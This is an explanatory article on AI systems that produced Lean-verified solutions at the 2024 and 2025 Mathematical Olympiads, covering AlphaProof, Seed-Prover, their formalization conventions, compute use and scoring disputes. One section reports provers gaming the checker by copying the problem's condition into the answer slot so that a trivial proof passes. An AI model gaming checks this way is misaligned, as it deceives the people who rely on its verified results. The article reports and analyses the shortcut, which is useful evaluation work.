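# Formally verified AI solutions at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 and 2025

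## The contest, the proof checker and the people who write the formal statement

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, first held in 1959. Each country may send up to six students. The problems require little beyond school mathematics but a lot of ingenuity, and AI developers use them to test mathematical reasoning. In July 2024 two systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six problems. In 2025 Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and Aristotle, from the American start-up Harmonic, each solved five of the six, although Seed-Prover finished one of them after the deadline. These systems write most of their proofs as computer code, which a proof checker can accept or reject without a human reader. The reliability of that result depends on what the checker checks and on the people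 who translate the contest problem into code.

### The contest

Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) allow pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators or computers. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The IMO asks for complete proofs, so a correct answer without an argument is not a solution. Graders award each solution a whole number of points from zero to seven, so the maximum total is 42.

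Medal thresholds vary with the difficulty of the papers because the Jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair, normally gives medals to at most half of the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. According to the IMO's *Results*, gold required 29 points in 2024, silver 22 and bronze 16. In 2025 the thresholds were 35, 28 and 19. Four complete solutions (28 points) were therefore one point short of gold in 2024 and exactly enough for silver in 2025. Five complete solutions (35 points) were exactly enough for gold in 2025, when 72 of 630 contestants reached that threshold.

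### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a proof is code that a computer can check. Here is a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement. It introduces two natural numbers, the hypotheses `ha` and `hb` that both are even, and, after the last colon, the goal. The word `Even` comes from Mathlib, Lean's library of definitions and proved theorems, where a number is even if it equals r + r for some r. The three lines below are tactics, commands that each advance the proof by a step. After each step, Lean displays the proof state, which lists the current hypotheses and the remaining goals. The first tactic unpacks `ha` into a number r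 and the fact that a = r + r. The second does the same for b, with a number s. The third gives r + s as the required half and calls `omega`, an arithmetic tactic, to confirm the sum. No goals remain, so the proof is complete. A user can leave a proof unfinished by writing `sorry` in its place, which Lean accepts with a warning. A problem given to an AI prover is usually a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof.

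Tactics can be large and complicated programs, but nobody has to trust them. As they run, they build a proof term, an object that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. A small core program called the kernel checks that this term is a valid proof of the stated theorem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on AlphaProof, relies on this arrangement for its claim of correctness.

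A proof that the kernel accepts therefore proves its formal statement, provided that the kernel is sound and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Which axioms a proof uses has to be checked. The tactic `native_decide`, for instance, runs compiled code and uses an extra axiom to accept the output as true, so anyone who relies on the proof must also trust the compiler. Joseph Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, does not accept such proofs as legitimate. Myers chaired the committee that selected candidate problems for the 2024 IMO and has written much of the existing material on how to state IMO problems in Lean.

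The kernel never checks the formal statement against the original problem in English, so a proof can pass even if the statement is wrong. Subtraction is a well-known source of such errors because 2 − 3 equals 0 on Lean's natural numbers. Myers recalls an AI attempt at an old IMO problem that ran into this mistake in miniF2F, a widely used collection of formalized competition problems. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had experts recheck two such collections and repaired about 15 errors in the 244 problems of miniF2F and about 20 in the 149 of FIMO, which draws on IMO shortlists.

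Machine translation has the same weakness. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, tested for it using problems that have only one answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to such a problem, the formal statement must be wrong. One problem asked how many children shared 12 candies if each child got 4. The formal version required only a divisor of 12, so Lean accepted both 3 and 6. The test caught 1.8% of the statements from a frontier model and at least 6.1% of those from smaller open translators. Both figures are lower bounds on the error rate, because many mistranslations never produce a second provable answer.

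### Problem 1 of 2024 in Lean

The opening problem of the 2024 IMO asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is divisible by n. (The brackets round a number down to an integer.) In the layout that Myers recommends, a Lean version could read:

```lean
import Mathlib

namespace IMO2024P1

def answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem result :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
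      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊(i : ℝ) * α⌋} = answer := by
  sorry

end IMO2024P1
```

The solver must fill in two blanks, both marked `sorry`. The one after `answer` is for a set of real numbers, and the last one is for a proof that this set is the right answer.

The right set is the even integers. If α = 2m, the sum equals mn(n + 1), a multiple of n. If α is an odd integer, n = 2 gives 3α, which is odd. Any other α differs from some even integer 2m by a nonzero number ε strictly between −1 and 1. Subtracting 2m from α changes the sum only by a multiple of n, so it is enough to look at ε. If ε is positive, take the first n with nε ≥ 1, which gives the sum 0 + … + 0 + 1 = 1. If ε is negative, take the first n with nε < −1, which gives −(n − 1) − 2 = −(n + 1). In both cases n is at least 2, so it does not divide the sum. A solver would fill the slot with `{α | ∃ k : ℤ, α = 2 * (k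 : ℝ)}` and turn this argument into tactics.

A much lazier entry also passes:

```lean
def answer : Set ℝ :=
  {α | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
    (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊(i : ℝ) * α⌋}
```

Now both sides of the equation are the same set, so the kernel accepts the one-word proof `rfl` ("true by definition"). Myers illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, phrased as the problem of finding every exponent n for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The set {1, 2} answers the problem, but Lean also immediately accepts a copy of the condition, which doesn't answer it.

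So a person has to check what was entered in the answer slot. The checker in *Compfiles*, a public catalogue of competition problems in Lean, prints the submitted answer for a human to judge. Lin and colleagues block the shortcut automatically by letting their prover propose new answers only where all the candidates are integers or finite decimals, but this doesn't work for a problem like this one, whose answer is an infinite set. In practice, Liu and colleagues often caught provers copying the condition when the empty slot was visible to them.

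Myers published these conventions in January 2025 in a repository called IMOLean, and most of them guard against formal statements that require less, or more, than the contest paper. A statement should cover everything contestants must prove, including both directions of an "if and only if", and leave a blank for any answer they must find. It should use Mathlib's definition of a standard notion, as with the floor function here, even if the contest paper defines it. Where Lean assigns a meaningless default value, such as 0 for division by zero, the formalizer should add the hypotheses left unstated in ordinary prose. Comments are removed before an AI sees the file.

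*The formal-imo benchmark*, the collection that Google DeepMind built for AlphaProof, does not follow all of these conventions. It keeps the answer in the file behind a marker, and it tends to put a problem's special terms in the hypotheses of one theorem, where Myers would define them separately.

### Giving the answer and finding it

Many benchmarks fill the answer slot in advance. Lean users call this "easy mode", and call the version with the empty slot "hard mode" or, in Myers's preferred term, "standard mode". The difference matters at the IMO because four of the five non-geometry problems in 2024 and all five in 2025 require finding an answer, as Myers noted in *IMO 2025 problem statements* (2025).

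Liu and colleagues measured how much a prover gains when the answer slot is already filled. They ran Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover, with 32 attempts per problem on three kinds of statement: those that contained the answer, those with an empty slot, and those where a general language model had first worked out an answer in prose and written it in. PutnamBench, the third collection in their test, comes from an American undergraduate contest.

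| What the prover received | miniF2F (244 problems) | PutnamBench (660) | FIMO (149) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the statement | 215 | 43 | 4 |
| Empty answer slot | 57 | 23 | 3 |
| Answer from a language model | 201 | 36 | 3 |

The drop from 215 to 57 is steeper than it looks, because 47 of the miniF2F problems don't ask for an answer. The prover solved 33 of those 47 in the run with the language model. If it solved about as many of them with the slots empty, it solved only about two dozen of the 197 problems that do ask for an answer.

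Part of that collapse probably comes from how the provers were trained rather than from the mathematics. Liu and colleagues attribute it to provers of this kind having seen few statements with an empty slot. The last row supports this explanation, since supplying the answer from another model recovers nearly all of the loss. That model found all of the miniF2F answers, 86% of the Putnam answers and only 61% of the FIMO answers, so finding the answer was still a real obstacle for it at olympiad level. The FIMO row has only three or four solved problems out of 149, too few to show how much having the answer helps with IMO-level proofs.

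Who filled the answer slot in the formal statement therefore matters for the contest results. A person who types in the known answer gives the system something that contestants have to find themselves. If a language model guesses the answer, as happened with AlphaProof in 2024, the system as a whole has found it, though its Lean prover has not.

### The human translator

Contestants get the problem in prose. A prover that starts from a Lean statement gets help that no student does, because a specialist has already interpreted the problem and written it in exact terms. Hubert and colleagues, whose experts wrote the 2024 statements by hand, reply that contestants may also receive the problems in translation. They add that the IMO judges they consulted cared mainly about whether the system could solve the problems once formally stated.

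The comparison is partly accurate. Each contestant may have the paper in up to three languages, and the team leader arranges the translation, which the Jury approves before the contest. But translating a problem into Lean does some of the mathematical interpretation that a translation from English into Korean leaves to the student. It does very little of this for Problem 1, where the Lean version follows the English almost symbol by symbol. It does more for Problem 5 of the same year, which asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters. To state this in Lean, someone has to decide what kind of mathematical object a strategy is and make sure that each move depends only on what earlier attempts have revealed. Contestants have to do that modelling alone, within the time limit.

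DeepMind's experts failed to write a correct formal statement of Problem 5 within the first day. Myers (2025), in *Suggested formalization conventions*, blames the single-theorem style and thinks the problem is "quite straightforward" to state with separate definitions. If that is right, the choice of style can hinder or help a prover, and outsiders cannot easily measure how much the formalizer influenced the result.

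The reply also does not address independence. Team leaders have an interest in their students' scores, and the Jury's approval is a check on that interest. No comparable body approves the Lean statements that an AI company writes for its own system. Myers (2022) was already asking for published conventions and independent review. Myers has since argued for one shared Lean version of each problem, much as each natural language normally has one version at the IMO. Myers wrote and offered such versions of all six problems in 2025, but according to Myers's account in *formal-imo (discussion)* (2025), the AI groups working in Lean either had not heard of the offer or preferred to write their own.

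### Why geometry took another route

In 2024, Lean users could not state many olympiad geometry problems without first writing new definitions. Hubert and colleagues explain that Mathlib had no definitions of incircles or congruent figures, and Problem 4 that year is about a triangle's incentre and incircle. A team can write the missing definitions itself, but it also needs basic lemmas to make them usable, and each new definition could contain an error. DeepMind gave Problem 4 to AlphaGeometry 2, which works in a specialized geometry language.

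Myers has been filling the gaps since, and had definitions of the incentre and excentre ready for review in April 2025. Myers's published list covers 32 IMO geometry problems from 2006 to 2025. Mathlib now has the terms to state 14 of them cleanly, but it still lacks terms the other 18 need, such as angle bisectors, arcs or convex quadrilaterals. The 2025 geometry problem is among the 14, so missing definitions were no longer an obstacle that year, though Myers knew of no AI group that wanted to attempt it in Lean. The benchmark in *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes 14 geometry problems among its 60, and human experts wrote and checked every statement.

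The AI solutions are not all "verified" in the same sense. AlphaGeometry's 2024 proof relied on a diagram to settle matters of configuration, such as the orientation of angles. For that reason, Myers classes it as an informal solution in *Harmonic*, a thread that Meiburg opened in 2025.

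## AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 at IMO 2024

Google DeepMind assigned the geometry problem at IMO 2024 to AlphaGeometry 2 and the other five problems to AlphaProof, which attempted them in Lean. Most public knowledge of AlphaProof comes from a paper by Hubert and colleagues, published in *Nature* in November 2025, sixteen months after the contest.

### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof treats a Lean proof as a single-player game. A position is a proof state, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. The design comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

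A neural network with 3 billion parameters guides the play. It reads the proof state as text, proposes six tactics at a time, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. Lean runs each proposal. AlphaProof discards the ones that fail, and the rest become branches of a search tree. The search then walks down from the root again and again, and at each state it follows the branch a with the highest score:

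```
score(a) = Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)
```

Q(a) measures how close the branch seems to be to a finished proof. It equals 0.99 to the power k − 1, where k is the estimated number of steps left, so a branch one step from the end gets 1 and a branch fifty steps away gets about 0.61. The rest of the formula is a bonus that is larger for branches the search has followed less often. N counts the visits to the state, and n(a) counts the visits to the branch. The factor c grows with N, from about 0.001 at the start to about 0.03 after 100 visits and 0.7 after 3,200, so the search gives more weight to rarely visited branches the longer it works at one state.

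The last factor, p(a), comes from the probability that the network gave the tactic, but AlphaProof greatly reduces the differences between tactics. With the settings that Hubert and colleagues list, a tactic with a probability of 1% gets about 98% of the weight of one with a probability of 100%. The network therefore guides the search mainly by proposing tactics and estimating how many steps are left. If the search visits a state many times, the network proposes six more tactics for it.

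Some tactics split a goal into parts, such as the two directions of an "if and only if". Every part must then be proved, whereas an ordinary state needs only one tactic that works. At a split, AlphaProof replaces Q with 1 − Q, which sends the search to the hardest part first. This saves effort, because proofs of the easy parts are useless if the hard part can't be proved. AlphaProof also values a split goal by its longest branch, which rewards the network for splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

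AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt because it has no opponent, whereas a chess program has to commit to a move before it sees the reply. The search stops when it finds a proof or uses up its budget. After a successful search, Lean checks the finished file again from scratch, and a separate command confirms that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

### Training on 80 million statements

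The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. This taught it to write Lean, but to get much better it had to practise on problems written in Lean, and there were far too few of them.

DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general language model, to translate problems into Lean. Experts first wrote about 2,500 translations by hand. The model then produced new translations of problems that already had a trusted Lean version, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the trusted one. DeepMind added the translations that passed to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. The finished translator produced about 80 million Lean versions of about 1 million problems.

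Many of the translated statements were wrong. On a test set of 50 IMO problems, the translator was correct 60% of the time overall, but 81.3% of the time in algebra and only 33.3% in combinatorics. Errors do less damage in training than in a contest, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The training program chose at random which to attempt.

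The network trained on each verified proof or disproof, but not on failed attempts. A scheduler gave more search to statements that AlphaProof had previously failed to prove or disprove, and rarely returned to those it could already prove reliably.

DeepMind used about 100,000 TPU-days for autoformalization and about 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning, so producing the problems took more compute than learning to solve them. Together this is nearly 500 years on a single chip, excluding the general pretraining. These figures are for the system described in the paper, and Hubert and colleagues write only that the contest version used "a similar training and inference methodology".

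### Test-time reinforcement learning

Lean gives no partial credit for an incomplete proof, so if AlphaProof never completes a proof of a hard problem, it learns nothing about that problem from its attempts. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) addresses this by training AlphaProof on easier variants of the problem.

Gemini writes variants of a problem directly in Lean, prompted with samples from a set of 791 example pairs, each containing a problem and a variant. A variant may be a special case, a generalization, a possible lemma or an analogous problem. Another program produces variants by making mechanical changes to the hypotheses and the goal. Promising variants are used to generate more, over up to 15 rounds, until the collection holds hundreds of thousands.

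AlphaProof runs its training loop on this collection of variants and the original problem together. Each variant it proves updates the network's weights, so the network proposes tactics better suited to the original problem. The process stops when AlphaProof solves the original problem. Hubert and colleagues trace the idea to George Pólya, whose book *How to Solve It* advises a stuck student to try a related problem.

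### The 2024 run

DeepMind ended the main training and fixed all settings before the IMO released the problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems by hand, taking more than a day for Problem 5, about a snail. In a side experiment, the team's automatic translator correctly formalized Problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three problems that AlphaProof solved. The hand translations were therefore not strictly necessary for AlphaProof's proofs, although someone would still have had to check the automatic ones.

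Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 ask for an answer as well as a proof. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, confirmed that the experts had left the answer slot empty. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, generated 500 candidate answers for each problem, and these included the right answer for all four problems. AlphaProof then tried to refute each candidate, searching for up to ten minutes per candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

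The gap comes from the problems themselves. A single counterexample usually refutes a wrong answer to Problem 1. For example, "all integers" fails at α = 1, because 1 + 2 is not divisible by 2. Problem 6 concerns functions f on the rational numbers that satisfy a certain condition. It asks for the smallest c such that f(r) + f(−r) never takes more than c different values, and the answer is 2. To refute a guess of 3, a prover must show that no such function reaches three values. That is a large part of the problem, so refutation alone can't have singled out the right answer.

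AlphaProof needed two to three days of TTRL for each of its three proofs, including the one for Problem 1, which most contestants solved. Problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics, remained unsolved. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay that draws on a talk by Hubert, the team thought AlphaProof might be close to one point of partial credit on Problem 3 and let it run for another day, but it did not earn the point.

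### What the proofs look like

Problem 2 asks for which positive integers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. Only a = b = 1 works. AlphaProof found the key step, which is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1. Its argument largely matches one of the official solutions.

Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who read the proofs in Wieser's thread, pointed out that the Lean code for this one opens with an induction on the number 12. The entire argument is in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. Lean's kernel accepts such detours as long as each step is valid. People added the explanatory comments in the published files.

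Problem 6 was the hardest of the year, and only five contestants solved it. A human solution typically begins by proving general facts about the function, for instance that different inputs give different outputs. *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports that AlphaProof apparently proved nothing of this kind. Instead, it repeatedly applied the given condition and worked through a very long list of cases. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* calls the method "surprisingly uninteresting". That is a fair criticism of a tool meant to help mathematicians understand something, but it doesn't weaken the contest result, because the IMO gives no points for elegance and finding a route through so many cases is still hard.

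### AlphaGeometry 2 and Problem 4

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes two families of automatic geometry provers. Algebraic provers turn the diagram into polynomial equations and calculate with them. Synthetic provers, including AlphaGeometry 2, start from the given facts about angles, lengths and circles and derive new ones, much as a student would.

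AlphaGeometry 2's deduction engine applies a fixed set of rules until no new fact follows. On its own, the engine solves 16 of the 50 problems that the team made from all IMO geometry problems between 2000 and 2024. Many of the others need an extra point in the diagram, which the engine cannot add. A language model based on Gemini proposes extra points, and the engine runs again with each proposal. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove. The full system solves 42 of the 50.

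The team trained the language model on about 300 million theorems. The engine produced them by drawing random diagrams and deducing everything it could from them, so the data included no human-written problems.

Problem 4 asks for a proof that two angles in a triangle diagram add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on the line from B through the incentre I, such that angle AEB is 90°. This creates pairs of similar triangles that connect the midpoint of AB to the rest of the figure, and its engine could then complete the proof. The system produced the proof 19 seconds after receiving the formal statement, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

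Later work suggests that the language model may not have been essential for a problem like this. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a prover that chooses extra points by heuristics. It solved the 2024 geometry problem within 20 seconds, and 28 of 30 older IMO problems. Adding points at random was enough to solve 25 of the 30, as many as the first AlphaGeometry had solved. Harder problems seem to need better-chosen points. The language-model agent described in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) solved 44 of the 50 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2, after training on only 13,000 examples.

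### Twenty-eight points

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist and former IMO gold medallist, and Joseph Myers graded the four solutions under the official rules and gave each full marks. The total of 28 was one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

Gowers raised two reservations in a thread on X. The more serious was that the students would certainly have scored higher if they had been given as much time per problem as the program. The other was that people had translated the problems into Lean, though he thought the program had done the essential mathematics. He also noted in the thread that only around 60 students had done better, Scientific American reported.

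The objection about time is the stronger of the two. Under the contestants' time limit, only Problem 4 would have counted, and its seven points are far below the 16 needed for bronze. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician active in the Lean community, asked in Wieser's thread whether anyone can claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem. However, wall-clock time depends on how many chips a company runs in parallel as well as on the method, and a proof is valid however long it took to find. The result supports a claim about which problems the system could solve, but not that it performed like a silver medallist under exam conditions.

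Gowers was nevertheless impressed, and Google DeepMind quotes his remark that finding such a non-obvious construction was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". In the *New York Times* that week, he called it "a fairly safe bet" that a useful research tool could not be far off. Buzzard doubted it, because IMO problems need only a small stock of known techniques. Two years later, Gowers wrote in a blog post that language models can prove difficult statements, and described their research results as "extraordinarily impressive". The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* discusses the post.

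### What more compute bought

Hubert and colleagues also ran AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems with four different compute budgets. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their figures.

| Average compute per problem | Method | Solved | Problems, approx. | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | search | 33.2% | 86 | – |
| 12 TPU-hours | search | 43.7% | 113 | 4.1 points |
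| 50 TPU-days | TTRL | 53.9% | 139 | 5.1 points |
| 500 TPU-days | TTRL | 58.3% | 150 | 4.4 points |

From the first row to the last, compute increases 360,000-fold and the share of problems solved rises by 25 percentage points. Each tenfold increase adds a steady four to five points, or about a dozen problems. More than half of the problems that AlphaProof solved with the largest budget were already solvable at two minutes. These budgets exclude training.

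Hubert and colleagues credit TTRL with a 15-point gain over search alone, but they compare 500 TPU-days of TTRL with 12 TPU-hours of search. Because TTRL used a thousand times as much compute, it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the method itself. A longer search would presumably have solved some of the additional problems too.

A larger budget helped least in combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues report that, between the smallest and largest budgets, the share of problems solved rose from 44.8% to 72.6% in algebra and from 38.6% to 75.7% in number theory. In combinatorics it rose from 11.2% to 20.3%, or about seven more problems out of 77. The two problems left unsolved at IMO 2024 were both in combinatorics. The training data may be part of the cause, since the translator was also weakest in combinatorics and so probably supplied fewer faithfully translated problems to practise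 on.

None of this shows how much compute the 2024 solutions used. The paper reports the time spent on the contest problems in days, not TPU-days, and two days on five thousand chips is a hundred times as much compute as two days on fifty.

The scores are now outdated as a measure of what provers can do. On PutnamBench problems kept out of its training, AlphaProof reached 56.1% with its largest budget, while the best earlier prover in the comparison had 5.3%. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two later systems, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, that each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest in Lean.

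Hubert and colleagues expect that training on AlphaProof's scale is beyond most academic groups, and they want to reduce the days of computation it needs per problem. They also point out that competition problems draw on a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematics keeps adding new ones. AlphaProof was built to solve problems rather than develop theories.

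## ByteDance's Seed-Prover at IMO 2025

In 2025 the IMO invited AI companies to take part for the first time. Some presented their work to students at a side event in Australia and privately tested their models on that year's problems. The IMO required them to submit their proofs by 18 July, the day before the closing ceremony, according to *Seed-Prover* (Luoxin Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the paper on ByteDance's system. Myers recalls in Meiburg's thread that the organizers did not regard this as a competition between AI systems. Myers also believes that the IMO was ready to supply Lean statements, but that the companies asked only for the English text. ByteDance had human experts write its own Lean statements.

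Jiang's forum thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025) reproduces the IMO's closing-day statement, in which IMO president Gregor Dolinar says the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much compute a company used and whether people helped. When the IMO confirms a score, it therefore confirms that the proofs were correct, but doesn't vouch for how the system produced them.

### Two gold-medal scores without Lean

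OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental language model had scored 35 points, enough for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Both models worked within the contestants' time limit, reading the problems in English and writing their proofs in natural language, so people had to grade them.

OpenAI chose its own graders. According to the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score. Myers did not think that any of the IMO's 91 graders, called coordinators, had assessed those proofs. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that coordinators did grade Gemini's proofs, by the same criteria as the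 students' work, and quotes Dolinar confirming Gemini's 35 points.

One of the graders objected to the phrase "officially graded" in a blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), calling such claims "misrepresentations at best" because consulting a few individual graders is not the same as going through the IMO's official channels. The grader also describes employees of an AI company bringing laptops to the dinner after the closing ceremony and asking graders to mark solutions on the spot. Dolinar's confirmation is good evidence that Google DeepMind's score had official backing, while OpenAI's had none, although OpenAI published its proofs for anyone to check.

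Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* also objects that AI models often write many solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the best solution. Seed-Prover makes far more attempts than any team of students could, but it doesn't have to judge which one is right because Lean checks its proofs.

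### Whole proofs built from lemmas

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. Seed-Prover, a language model that ByteDance trained to write Lean, writes a whole proof before Lean checks it. It begins with lemmas and then uses them to prove the main theorem. Luoxin Chen and colleagues illustrate the layout with a toy theorem, which could read:

```lean
lemma step_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by norm_num
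lemma step_two : 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 := by norm_num

theorem toy : 1 + 2 = 3 := by
  linarith [step_one, step_two]
```

Lean can check each lemma separately. If the proof of `step_two` fails, `step_one` is still proved, and the next attempt can focus on `step_two`. Seed-Prover keeps the lemmas it proves across all its attempts at a hard problem in a shared pool, so one attempt can use lemmas proved in another. AlphaProof's TTRL instead stores progress on a problem in the network's weights.

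When Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error messages, the lemmas proved so far and its summary of the failed attempt, and writes a new version. Luoxin Chen and colleagues observed two main kinds of revision. One repairs the Lean syntax, and the other reworks the outline of the proof and may replace the argument entirely.

ByteDance trained Seed-Prover with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it did not, and penalising it for failing to write lemmas first. The team randomly added hints, natural-language proofs, failed lemmas and Lean errors to the prompts, so the model practised using the material it would receive during revision. The revision loop developed out of Delta-Prover, a separate ByteDance project that gets existing language models to write Lean proofs, as the ByteDance researcher Zheng Yuan explained in Rute's thread *Delta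 Prover* (2025).

### Light, medium and heavy search

Seed-Prover has three settings, which differ in how much work it does on a problem.

In the light setting, Seed-Prover makes 8 to 16 separate attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times. This takes one or two hours and is comparable to writing 64 to 256 whole proofs. Seed-Prover proved Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO in this setting, but with revision turned off it needed 8,192 samples, 32 to 128 times as many. Luoxin Chen and colleagues give this comparison for only one problem, so it does not establish how much revision typically helps.

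The medium setting adds a second loop inside the first. When the model writes a difficult lemma that it can't prove, the system runs a separate light search on that lemma, with eight attempts and up to eight revisions each. Any lemma proved this way goes into the prompt for the next revision of the main proof. Finished proofs can exceed 1,000 lines, and a run takes hours to days.

Seed-Prover solved Problem 1 of 2024, the floor-function problem, in the medium setting. The problem rates only 5 on a scale of difficulty for human contestants, while the 2022 problem solved in the light setting rates 15. The team warns that these ratings may not match the difficulty of writing a proof in Lean.

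Both settings work towards a proof of the problem itself, while the heavy setting first explores the problem more widely. A proposer module writes conjectures, 10 to 50 at a time, until it has about 5,000. For a problem about an unknown function, these might include that the function is increasing, that it is periodic or that it never takes the same value twice. Seed-Prover tries to prove or refute each conjecture with a light search, adds the proved ones to the lemma pool and uses them to propose more. The first 5,000 conjectures could require between 320,000 and 1.3 million written proofs, at 64 to 256 per conjecture, although easy ones will need far fewer.

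After several days the pool contains thousands of facts, too many for one prompt. The system removes irrelevant lemmas and those with very short proofs. It ranks the rest partly by how often attempts to prove them succeeded, since those that were rarely proved tend to matter most. It then uses a few hundred of the best in a final attempt in the medium setting. Luoxin Chen and colleagues argue that this broad search can solve problems that the model cannot solve in ordinary prose.

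### The five proofs

For problems that ask for an answer, ByteDance's general reasoning model, Seed1.6-Thinking, proposed candidates before the experts wrote the Lean statements. The paper gives neither the number of candidates nor the method of choosing between them. The system then searched for proofs of Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 in the medium and heavy settings in parallel. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's AI research team, published these times, proof lengths and scores on 23 July:

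| Problem | Subject | Successful method | Time | Lean proof | Certified points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | combinatorics | heavy | 4 more days after the contest | 4,000 lines | 2 |
| 2 | geometry | Seed-Geometry | 2 seconds | none | 7 |
| 3 | number theory | heavy | 3 days | 2,000 lines | 7 |
| 4 | number theory | heavy | 3 days | 4,000 lines | 7 |
| 5 | combinatorics and algebra | medium | within 1 day | length not given | 7 |
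| 6 | combinatorics | none | – | none | 0 |

The proof of Problem 5 differs from the human solutions that were publicly known. The paper's list of searches does not include Problem 6, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles needed for a certain arrangement on a 2025 × 2025 grid.

Seed-Geometry solved Problem 2 after a person had written it in the system's own geometry language. Its design resembles that of AlphaGeometry 2. ByteDance rewrote the deduction engine of an earlier system, TongGeometry, in C++, which made it about 100 times faster. The company then generated over 230 million practice problems in just over a week. The language model that proposes extra points receives only the diagram, not the statement to be proved. Seed-Geometry solved 43 of 50 IMO geometry problems, compared with 42 for AlphaGeometry 2, and 22 of 39 harder problems from IMO shortlists, compared with 19.

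Seed-Geometry's proof of Problem 2 is not in Lean. ByteDance had Lean proofs of three other problems by the deadline and later added a fourth.

### Thirty points, or five out of six

The certified total was 30 points, a silver-medal score. The abstract of the *Seed-Prover* paper reports that the two systems took part in IMO 2025 and proved "5 out of 6 problems", which includes the late proof of Problem 1. The results table distinguishes the four problems proved during the contest from the total of five reached afterwards. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Prover* (2025), the public repository with the proofs, notes that the IMO did not score the late proof. Full marks for Problem 1 would have raised the total to 35, a gold-medal score.

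Problem 1 concerns the points (a, b) where a and b are positive integers and a + b ≤ n + 1. These points form a triangle, and a line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any of the triangle's sides. The task is to find how many lines can be sunny when n different lines together cover all the points. For every n ≥ 3, the possible numbers are 0, 1 and 3.

Half of the solution is a construction for each of these numbers. For n = 3, three sunny lines can cover the six points in pairs: (1, 1) with (2, 2), (1, 2) with (3, 1), and (1, 3) with (2, 1). Each increase in n adds one diagonal of points, which one extra non-sunny line covers.

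The other half is proving that no other number is possible, which can be done with a short argument. The boundary of the triangle contains 3n − 3 of the points, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. If n is at least 4, then n such lines cover at most 2n boundary points, which is too few, so at least one line runs along a side. That line is not sunny, and removing it leaves the same problem for n − 1 with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this leads to n = 3, where checking a few cases rules out having exactly 2 sunny lines.

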